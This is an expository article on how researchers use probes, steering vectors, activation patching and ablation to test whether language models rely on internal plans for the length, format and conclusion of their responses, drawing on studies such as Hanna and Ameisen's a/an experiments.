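# Testing by intervention whether language models use internal plans for the length, structure and answers of their responses

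## What it means to test a response plan by intervention

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. This procedure has no separate step for outlining the response. Yet researchers can often use the numbers inside a model just before it begins to answer to predict features of the answer, such as its rough length, format or conclusion.

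Information about a coming response that can be read from inside the model is a decodable correlate of the response, whether or not the model uses it. A response plan is an internal representation of a feature of the coming response that the model uses to produce that feature. To test whether such information is a plan, researchers intervene by changing it while the model is running, then check whether the text changes to match.

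The features at issue are a response's length, structure and answer. A bedtime story might be 150 words long, or 900. Advice on what to pack for a week of hiking might be a bulleted list or paragraphs. When asked whether to take the train or the bus, a model might write out several considerations and then choose the train. In that last case, the question is whether the model already represented "train" internally before it wrote the first consideration, and whether that representation caused the choice.

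### Hidden states and how later tokens read them

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of rhyming in open models, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. A 200-token prompt therefore produces 12,800 hidden states before the model writes the first word of its answer, and a plan could be stored in any one of them or spread across many.

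Each layer adds to what the layer below it produced instead of overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state after any layer as the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers have added up to that point. This running sum is called the residual stream. Many interventions add a vector to the stream because layers also work by adding to it.

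Multi-layer perceptrons and attention do the adding. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then brings a weighted mixture of what they hold into the current position. Information therefore never moves from a later position to an earlier one.

Editing the hidden state at the prompt-end position, the last token before the response starts, can change the response in two ways. The edit can change the first token of the response, which then affects what follows, and the model can also access the edited state through attention at every later token. The distinction matters because an edit that only makes the model open with "Here is a list" may lead to a list through those visible words, without any hidden plan.

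Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why a hidden state should contain information about a token fifty positions later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at an early position that is useless there but helps later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help at the current position happen to be useful later too. The experiments suggested that breadcrumbs were the better explanation in small models such as GPT-2, and that pre-caching mattered more in larger ones.

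Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a more mundane possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so if training builds a feature because position 80 needs it, the model may compute that feature at position 20 too, whether or not it is needed there. In one of their toy tasks, a small transformer saw a run of random tokens and then had to repeat whichever had occurred most often. Tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't help the model predict the random tokens, but the researchers could still read that token from the model during the random part. They could read it less well when they trained the model with pre-caching or circuit sharing switched off.

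Of these explanations, only pre-caching resembles preparation, and reading a hidden state does not distinguish it from breadcrumbs or circuit sharing. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story continuation, therefore treats whether future events can be read from hidden states and how editing those states affects the events as separate questions.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

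Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier or regression. To build one for length, a researcher might collect several thousand prompts, record the hidden state at the prompt-end position for each, let the model answer, count the tokens in each answer, and fit the probe to predict the count from the state. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the states contain information about length.

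A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the probe is separate from the model, so its accuracy shows only a correlation between the model's states and the property being probed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with an analogy. With the right apparatus, you might work out a word from the ripples its letters make on a pond, but this would be no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

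*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a clear example of how a probe can succeed on a model that doesn't plan. The example is a hypothetical model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the hidden state at the 4, a probe can always correctly predict that the token three places later will be 10. But the model doesn't need a plan to get there, because each step requires only the last number and the rule of adding two. The probe learned the step from 4 to 10 from its own training examples. Hanna and Ameisen direct this argument at work that treats successful probing as planning, including *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025).

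Real prompts can have the same structure in a less obvious form. A request for a haiku leads to a short response. A probe at the end of the prompt may predict that shortness very well simply because the state there encodes the request for a haiku. The model may then write three lines and stop without having represented a length anywhere.

Older experiments suggest that a trained network can carry information it does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks of a pre-transformer design to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences. Probe accuracy was about 83 per cent on one of the networks, where guessing gives 50, and practically the same on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information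 came from ready-made word vectors. When the researchers started such a network from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 61 per cent.

A probe can also find little information in a state that affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count in the states at the objects' positions, yet replacing those states flipped the prediction. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the states at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

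### Adding, replacing and removing

Steering adds a vector, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden states while it generates a response. A common method for computing one for length is to subtract the average hidden state before short answers from the average before long ones. If the vector captures length, adding it should lengthen the response and subtracting it should shorten it.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from the same place in another run. A researcher might take the state at the end of a prompt that led to a bulleted list, use it to replace the state at the end of a prompt that led to paragraphs, and see which format the model produces.

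Ablation removes a direction or component from the hidden states and changes the rest as little as possible. If a feature of the response depended on what was removed, that feature should change or get worse.

### Presence, influence and reliance

When a paper reports that a model plans its responses, the evidence may support any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

*Presence*, the weakest claim, is that the hidden states contain information about the coming response. Probes can establish this if they beat a sensible baseline. Barez and colleagues describe one such baseline, a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to fit patterns.

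*Influence* is the claim that changing the information changes the response in the corresponding way. Steering and patching can test this claim. Information can be present without influencing the response. For example, *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) examined models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. Probes could identify from those vectors which task the model was working on, but pushing the vectors along the relevant direction barely changed the text.

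In a sharper case, Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets and showed that probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, in the largest model they tested from each of three families. They then replaced the states at the line break, across all layers, with states from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67 per cent of completions, compared with 1 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. In those last two models, the same replacement at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in about three quarters of completions, so the rhyme information they used was at that word. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite the small sample.

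*Reliance* is the claim that the unedited model uses the information to produce the response. By the definition above, information is a response plan only if the model relies on it. Influence does not guarantee reliance, because an edit may change the response through a process that the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can act on several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through pathways that have little to do with the supposed mechanism. Ma and Rui leave open whether the state at the line break in their own experiment matters only when someone inserts a foreign one. Influence is enough for a developer who just wants shorter answers, but the claim that the model plans its length requires reliance.

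Ablation is the most direct test of whether a model relies on a plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". They found features inside the models that represent the word "accountant" and are already active before the article. When they set these features to zero in cases that the model had got right, the probability of the correct article fell. They call this influence of a later word on an earlier one backward planning. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen features only occasionally did harm. The effect was confined almost entirely to examples that call for "an" rather than the more common "a", so a model may rely on a plan for only some prompts within a task.

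A drop in performance after ablation supports the claim that the model relies on what was removed, provided that removing something arbitrary of the same size does not cause a similar drop. The absence of a drop is much harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another pathway may sustain the behaviour. Erasure is also imperfect and may leave some of the target information in place or damage neighbouring information.

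Taking the direction for an edit straight from a probe is also risky, because the probe's weights may fall largely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split model activations into separate features and compared those that a probe depends on with those that drive the model's behaviour. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing features that only the probe used, or random features.

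### The order of a test

Before editing the model, researchers state which feature of the response they are testing, how they will measure it in the finished text, and what result would count against a plan. They then use probes to find layers and positions worth editing, which takes little compute. Since a probe can miss states that matter, it is safer to try the edit at other places too. Researchers next choose a direction or donor state and the place and size of the edit, then compare responses with and without it on prompts that were not used to construct it. They have to compare the rest of the text as well as the target feature, since an edit may shorten a response by making it incoherent.

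*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) is a usable template for the steps that follow probing, though it studies the language in which a model writes. It steers along a direction inside the model that separates one language from another, then removes that direction to test whether the model's behavior depends on it. As a control, it adds random directions scaled to match the size of the real edit. If a random edit of the same size had the same effect, the result would not be evidence about language in particular.

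Readers can judge a published test faster by starting with its conclusion and working out whether it is a claim of presence, influence or reliance. They can then look for the experiment that tests that claim. Next, they can check whether the edit had a larger effect than a control of equal size, whether reversing its direction reversed its effect, and whether the edit stayed within the range of differences that occur between ordinary runs. For example, steering a model towards longer answers shows influence, but this is not enough to conclude that the model plans its length, because that is a claim of reliance.

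## Stating the plan so that an intervention could refute it

The claim "the model plans its answer" is too vague to test. A believer can say that an edit to the hidden states hit the plan if the answer changes, and that the plan is somewhere else if it doesn't. So before the edit, researchers have to write down where they predict the model holds the plan and which feature of the response the plan should affect.

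Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026) shows how easily a badly chosen target can spoil a test. Sion tested whether a model choosing between two branching paths also represents the path it does not take, and the original target was the end point of that path. Before measuring any hidden states, Sion found that in 300 trial problems this end point always carried the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. Sion switched to a point partway along the path and fixed the baselines that the probe had to beat. The probe named the right point in both members of a matched pair of problems 2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. The prediction failed, which was possible only because Sion had set the criterion beforehand.

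### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two conditions, either of which an edit can refute. Forward planning means that a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text in which the word fits.

Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". If researchers ablate that representation and the model no longer writes "Austin", the representation meets the condition for forward planning. To meet the condition for backward planning, it would also have to cause the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital. The model may just have looked up the answer early.

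A response plan, as defined earlier, requires only the forward condition, so a published result can establish one without showing that the model writes intermediate text that leads up to the planned content. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, count planning as successful only if the intermediate text also makes the goal word more likely. They check this by deleting the goal word and the context that called for it, then letting the model fill the gap. If the remaining text prepares for the word, the model should supply a suitable one more often than chance, as it did for the rhymes they tested. This check is useful because an edit can change the intermediate text without making it better suited to what follows.

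### Planning or improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, contrast planning with improvising, where the model settles on each token only when it gets there. They work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's output as a small number of active features, each ideally tied to one concept. A feature belongs to a plan for a later token if it meets two criteria:

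- *Future-Token Encoding*: when the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores over the vocabulary, the later token is among the highest.
- *Precursor Influence*: when they subtract that direction at an earlier position, the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation. They make no judgment if the token already occurs in the prompt or the edit turns the output into nonsense.

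They applied these criteria to Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model completed a rhyming couplet without any sign of planning, although earlier researchers had found planning on the same couplet in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then tested 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve, and found planning on 13 and improvisation on 11. They gave the other 36 neither label. One of the planning cases asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, and the model's solution began with `digits.sort()`. Features for "sort" were already active when the model was about to write "digits". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model began with `max_num = 0` instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

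The base model, which was not instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it had features for a token in the correct formula and for a token in a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong token, it wrote the correct formula. A model can therefore plan and still get the answer wrong, so a test should compare the text with the plan the researchers identified, not with the correct answer.

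I think the second criterion is less demanding than it looks. In another problem, the model had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Suppressing features for the "1" made it close the bracket instead. This removed the "1", but so would any other edit that made the model close the bracket, even one unrelated to "1". Comparing the result with that of an unrelated edit of the same size would help to settle whether the effect was specific to those features, but the criteria don't include this comparison.

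The criteria are too strict for a length plan, however. Such a plan might not change the next token, and no single token means "about 300 words".

### Why a model writes "an" before "accountant"

The a/an experiment is a cleaner test because the article is a single token with two possible values, and the right one depends on the noun that follows. If a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" is coming, it meets the condition for backward planning.

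Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". They put one completed example before each description, since the models otherwise continued with something other than an article. They then measured recall, the share of cases calling for an article in which the model wrote it. Every size of Qwen3 had a recall above 80 per cent for "a". For "an", the results depended on size:

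| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero, since these models always wrote "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising with size |
| 14 billion | Above 80 per cent |

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the cause using transcoders, auxiliary networks that each learn to imitate one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons. Given the perceptron's input h, a transcoder computes a list of feature activations z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f replaces negative values with zero. It then approximates the perceptron's output as W_dec z + b_dec. For these models, z has 163,840 entries, but training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token, so researchers can examine the few active features and see which texts activate them most.

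Transcoders also allow precise edits. The researchers change the activations from z to z′ and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the perceptron's real output. Because this adds only the difference, any part of that output the transcoder fails to reproduce stays the same.

A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and was linked to the coming noun. It was linked if it raised the score of the noun or of the noun's first letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the accountant example, planning features activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

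Removing these features lowered the probability of "an", as described earlier. Hanna and Ameisen also multiplied the features' activations by five in cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism in a weaker form. When these models failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded.

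In the baseline, zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally lowered the model's performance, but multiplying them by five did not improve it. The second result is more informative, because almost any damage can lower performance, while few arbitrary edits will raise the probability of one particular correct word.

The direction that represents "accountant" might still just happen to overlap with the direction that raises the score of "an", in which case the model would need no intermediate step to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the edits with all the other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an". Consistent with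 this, when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

The boost, like the zeroing, had little effect on examples that call for "a", probably because "a" is the default, which the model writes even without information about the coming noun. The model therefore still writes "a" when researchers remove the representation of "therapist", and boosting that representation can correct few errors because the model rarely gets these examples wrong. These examples had about as many planning features as the others, so the noun was present in the hidden states, but the choice of article hardly relied on it. A test of any plan therefore needs prompts on which following the plan requires a different output from the model's default, and averaging over all prompts can hide a real effect.

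### Whether "an accountant" is one stored unit

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case writing "an" would be no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with a task in which the model reads "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there" and has to continue with "is" or "are", depending on a number that it has yet to write. The model has to work out that number from the prompt, and it is not plausible that it stores "is 1 cat left" as one word.

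The results on 360 such examples were similar. Models of all sizes did well when the answer was "are", the more common word. When it was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters had perfect recall. Setting the planning features to zero hurt performance and boosting them helped, again only for "is". The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still nearly always continued with the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

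This reply shows that the models plan in the is/are task, but strictly it leaves open whether "an accountant" is a stored unit. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, provide more direct evidence. They created 500 artificial words by giving invented input vectors to a token that never occurred in training, so the models could not have stored "an" together with any of these words. They put each word into a Chinese sentence and had three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters translate it into English. Then they varied only the part of the vector that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. As this part moved toward the vowel end, the models' preference moved from "a" to "an", though they preferred "an" at the vowel end less strongly than "a" at the consonant end.

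The artificial word was already in the prompt, so the models did not have to anticipate it. Kim and Lee also studied ordinary Wikipedia sentences, keeping those where the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word. They used the hidden state just before the article to forecast the word after it, and at the best layers the right word was among the top five forecasts about 90 per cent of the time. When they changed only the part of this forecast that concerns the word's first sound, 84 to 90 per cent of the articles flipped at the best layer of each model. They acknowledge that this does not identify the exact computation. An edit so close to the output might also change the article directly, and Hanna and Ameisen designed their frozen-feature run to test that possibility.

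Together, these results make the single-unit objection weak. They also raise a question about how large a model must be to plan, since Kim and Lee's models have far fewer than the 14 billion parameters that Qwen3 needed. Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. When they steered a model at the end of a question towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", both the noun and the article before it shifted. But Maar and colleagues measured whether steering could change the article, and Kim and Lee selected sentences that the models already handled correctly. Hanna and Ameisen instead measured how often a model writes "an" without steering. A small model could have a working link from noun to article that is usually too weak to overcome its tendency to write "a".

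Hanna and Ameisen's method worked poorly in Spanish, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before the noun. Recall of "la" never exceeded 60 per cent, and the edits had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active. The method worked better in Chinese, which requires a measure word before many nouns, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping in the planning features from another sentence produced that sentence's measure word in up to 52 per cent of cases. With indirect effects blocked, the effect was about half as large. There were only ten sentences, so this is suggestive at best.

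### Predictions for a length, a format and an answer

To apply this design to whole responses, researchers need a counterpart to the article, an early stretch of text that the plan should shape. This might be the pace of a story's opening for a length plan, the sentence that introduces a list for a format plan, or the considerations that come before the verdict for an answer plan.

In the table below, the edit replaces the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from a run that had the other outcome. "Control" means an unrelated edit of the same size.

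| Claim | What should change | What should stay the same | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length.** The model represents that its bedtime story will run to about 900 words, and uses this to decide when to end. | The story moves towards 150 words and gets to its main event sooner. The opposite edit lengthens a short story. | The topic, the fluency and the presence of a proper ending. | The word count moves no more than under the control, or it falls only because the story breaks off or becomes incoherent. |
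| **Format.** The model represents that its packing advice will be a bulleted list, and uses this to lay out the text. | The advice comes out as paragraphs, with a lead-in that suits them. | The items it recommends and the approximate length. | The list survives as often as under the control. If the difference vanishes once both runs continue from the same neutral first sentence, the edit worked only through the opening words. |
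| **Answer.** The model represents "train" before it writes any considerations, and uses this to reach its verdict. | The verdict becomes "bus", and the considerations start to favour the bus. | The facts from the prompt and the options under discussion. | "Bus" is no more frequent than under the control, or the edit produces other answers just as often. If the verdict changes but the considerations still favour the train, only backward planning fails. |

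Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a change they expect, because editing a real plan may have only a partial effect. When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards a different noun from the one a question strongly suggested, the model used the new noun much less often than it does when a question calls for that noun. They suspect that the model spreads its answer over several positions and layers, so editing one position or layer affects only part of the answer.

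An edit that has no effect refutes the claim that the plan is at the edited place, provided that the same method works somewhere it should. In Ma and Rui's couplets, for example, replacements failed at the line break but worked at the rhyme word, which counts against a rhyme plan at the line break.

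## Choosing the direction, the place and the size of the edit

Even when a model has a plan, an edit to its hidden states can miss the plan if it is made in a direction that has little effect on the model's output, or at a layer too late to change the plan's effects. A large enough edit in almost any direction will also change the text, whether or not it affects a plan. Researchers therefore have to choose the direction, place and size of the edit before they can interpret the result.

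### The formulas and a two-number example

Let h be the hidden state at one token position after one layer, and h′ the state after the edit. To steer, researchers add a multiple of the steering vector v, where the multiplier α is the steering strength:

h′ = h + αv

To remove a direction, they scale v to length 1, which gives d, and cancel whatever sets h apart from the average state μ along d:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

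Activation patching needs no direction, because it swaps in the whole donor state:

h′ = h_donor

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of several thousand. They average (3, 1) before long answers and (1, 1) before short ones. The difference of means is v = (2, 0), so d = (1, 0). If there are equally many runs of each kind, μ = (2, 1). A new prompt produces h = (1.5, 2).

| Edit | Calculation | Result |
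|---|---|---|
| Add v | (1.5, 2) + (2, 0) | (3.5, 2) |
| Subtract v | (1.5, 2) − (2, 0) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Remove d | (1.5, 2) − (−0.5)(1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Patch in a state from a long-answer run | Copy (3.2, 0.5) | (3.2, 0.5) |
| Add a control direction as long as v | (1.5, 2) + (0, 2) | (1.5, 4) |

Removal sets the first number to 2 in every run, so long and short answers no longer differ along d. If researchers forget μ and subtract (h·d)d, they get (0, 2). That is past the short-answer average, so they would be steering towards short answers while believing that they had removed the difference.

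The patch changes both numbers, so if the answer gets longer, either could be the cause. In a real model, the topic of the donor prompt could be too. The advantage is that the patched state is one the model actually produced, whereas 3.5 and −0.5 both lie beyond the averages of their groups.

### Means, probes and trained vectors

The difference of means is the simplest way to get v, but it captures everything that differs between the two sets of runs. If the long answers are essays and the short ones name capital cities, v will represent the type of answer as well as its length. Sampling many answers to one prompt doesn't solve this at the prompt-end position, because the state there is the same for every answer. Researchers have to match the prompts for topic and type instead, or compare the same prompts with and without an instruction about length.

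Another possible direction is a probe's weight vector, w. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, so moving h along w raises the probe's score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. However, this may not be the direction that changes the response most.

The two-number example shows why it may not. Suppose that within each group the two numbers rise and fall together, perhaps because difficult topics raise both. A good probe then uses the second number to estimate how much of the first comes from the topic, and subtracts that part. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_long − μ_short), where Σ describes how the numbers vary together within a group. If each number has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9. A step of length 2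 along them takes h from (1.5, 2) to about (3.0, 0.7). Much of the step goes into lowering the second number, which has the same average before long and short answers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the choice of direction matters in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from the probe to the difference of means, and compared their effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. The best probes scored a true answer above a false one, or a positive review above a negative one, in 96 to 98 per cent of random pairs, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But steering towards true answers with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two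 steered about equally well. We can't know in advance which case length resembles, so it is worth trying both directions.

A probe can also give weight to a correlate that later layers ignore. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, estimated how strongly small movements of the hidden state affect the output. In four models, most of this sensitivity was in a median of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of those available. They then trained probes for 50 concepts using only the 128 directions with the most effect on the output. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17 per cent in Meta's Llama and 118 per cent in Google's Gemma, with the other two models in between. The ordinary probes had evidently put weight on directions that they barely needed for detection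 and that did little for steering. However, the restricted probes often only matched the difference of means, so the result is more useful for explaining why probes steer badly than for justifying their use.

The remaining option is to train the vector v by freezing the model and adjusting v until the edited model assigns a higher probability to the desired output. Success is weak evidence of a plan, since training may find a vector that forces long answers through a process the model never uses without the edit.

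A trained vector is more informative when it fails. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model of 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for a direction that would correct its reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, probes ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time. But they found no direction that consistently improved the reasoning, whether they took it from a probe, a difference of means or training on correct answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with seven ways of choosing a direction, three of which involved training, though its evaluations were small. Correctness may be an unusually hard target, because adding a vector can hardly supply a calculation that the model hasn't done, whereas most models can already write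 a longer answer to almost any question.

### Which layers and which tokens

The best layer for steering differs between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used differences of means to steer seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has 28.

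The best layer can also differ between targets within one model. *Steering the Language Axis* steered a 24-layer Qwen model from English to Chinese most cleanly at layers 17 to 23, while steering was less effective at layer 12. From English to Spanish, layers 5 to 7 worked as well as layers 17 to 21. A researcher who looks for a length plan only at a layer where another property steered well may therefore miss it.

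The right position can be even less obvious. Shafran and Geva give the example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", where the goal is to make the model answer "green". They estimated the effect of a small push towards "green" at each token. The output was most sensitive to changes at the last token, but most of the change from a push there went into something other than "green". A push at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as a push at the last token.

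Researchers can edit one layer or all of them, and one token or every token. These choices determine what a successful edit can show:

| Where the edit applies | What a change in the text shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | The later text depends on this hidden state | Whether the effect passes only through the next few words |
| All layers, one token | The later text depends on something at this token | Which layer holds it |
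| One layer, every generated token | The direction influences the text | Whether a plan existed before the model started writing |
| All layers, every generated token | The model can write the other kind of response under constant pressure | Where and when it would normally decide |

Steering at every token is a poor test of a length plan, although it is popular because it has large effects. If a model has a 1 in 300 chance of ending its answer at each token, its answers will average 300 tokens. Steering that doubles this chance at every token will cut the average to 150, even if nothing in the model represents length.

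*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges the same limit. The researchers took a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event in a story will change a relationship between characters, and added it at the last token of the prompt and every token after that. This changed the share of such events in the stories, but the researchers did not conclude that the hidden state at any particular point determined the next event.

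Editing only the prompt-end position tests more directly whether the model had a plan before it started writing. If that edit fails, the model may have kept the same information at another token. A useful compromise is to run the edit in three separate modes, as *Steering the Language Axis* did: only while the model reads the prompt, only while it writes, or throughout. If the model forms a plan while reading, the edit should change that plan in the first mode.

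### How far to push, and in both directions

A steering strength of 2 is hard to interpret on its own, because vectors and hidden states differ in length between layers and models. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unedited states at that layer. In the two-number example, v has length 2 and h has length 2.5, so adding v changes the state by 80 per cent of the state's original length, which is a very large edit.

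*Steering the Language Axis* sets a strength of 1 equal to the average gap between English and Chinese states. Several of its cleanest results needed strengths of 2 or 3, which move a typical English state well past the typical Chinese one. Edits this large can show that a direction influences the output, but to learn what happens in ordinary runs, researchers also need natural-scale edits, which stay within the differences that occur without intervention.

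Researchers don't know the right strength beforehand, so they try a range of positive and negative values. Raj used nine, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Testing both signs matters because damage to the model often shifts a measurement in the same direction whichever sign is used. For example, a damaged model may write less under either sign, and a researcher who only tried to shorten answers would mistake the damage for success.

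In the story study, pushing the Allen Institute's OLMo model towards relationship events at the second-highest of six strengths raised their share by 17 percentage points, and pushing away lowered it by 24. In Gemma, a probe predicted the next event about as well, but pushing in either direction lowered the share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated. Testing only the push away from relationship events would have made the edit seem to work in Gemma.

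Raj found a milder version in free-form answers, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 4. Flattery scored 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under both positive and negative steering, although the same vectors had worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues had earlier found some concepts for which the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect, and others that did not respond at any layer or strength.

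The choice of prompts matters as much as the steering strength. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. A request for the capital of France is very unlikely to get a 900-word answer, so failing to produce one by steering doesn't show whether the model has a length plan. Prompts that people could reasonably answer in either 100 or 500 words make a fairer test.

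### Controls, broken text and new prompts

In *Steering the Language Axis*, the language direction changed the output language far more than random vectors of the same length did at layer 18 of the Qwen model. At a strength of 5, it made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random vectors. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for random vectors. The difference was smaller in a small Llama model, where random vectors in the late layers also caused some drift between languages.

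Random vectors are a weak control. Shafran and Geva found that differences of means disturb the output almost twice as much as random vectors of equal length, so they may outperform random vectors partly for reasons unrelated to the target. Raj added two stricter controls. One recomputes the difference of means after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counts as positive. The other scales a random vector until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real difference of means does. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while all the controls had an effect near zero.

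Comparing a vector with a random one can miss a lack of specificity that comparing it with other meaningful vectors would reveal. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector and between 0.61 and 0.67 for three other structured vectors of the same magnitude. In Llama, the right vector scored 0.82 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. The equivalent control for a response-length vector would be a vector for something like formality or topic. If the control lengthens answers just as much, the original vector is not specific to length.

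Researchers also have to read the steered text. At the last layer of the Qwen model, almost any push towards Chinese produced Chinese characters, but the output tended to collapse into repetition. Automatic counts of repeated phrases detect this, but not a change of subject. *Steering the Language Axis* describes its steered text as preserving meaning, yet one of its examples changes the subject. The original reply discusses a diabetes specialist named in the prompt, while in the Spanish reply the model writes that it hopes the information is useful and asks what the query is about.

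Answers that run on until they hit the token limit are a particular problem when measuring length. Raj reran such answers with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 12 of 288 matched sets still contained one that did not finish. Raj excluded these sets, which is reasonable in a study of flattery, but in a study of length they are part of the outcome. If an edit leaves 95 answers unchanged at 200 tokens and makes 5 run on to the limit, the average is 395 tokens. Researchers should report the median and count unfinished answers separately.

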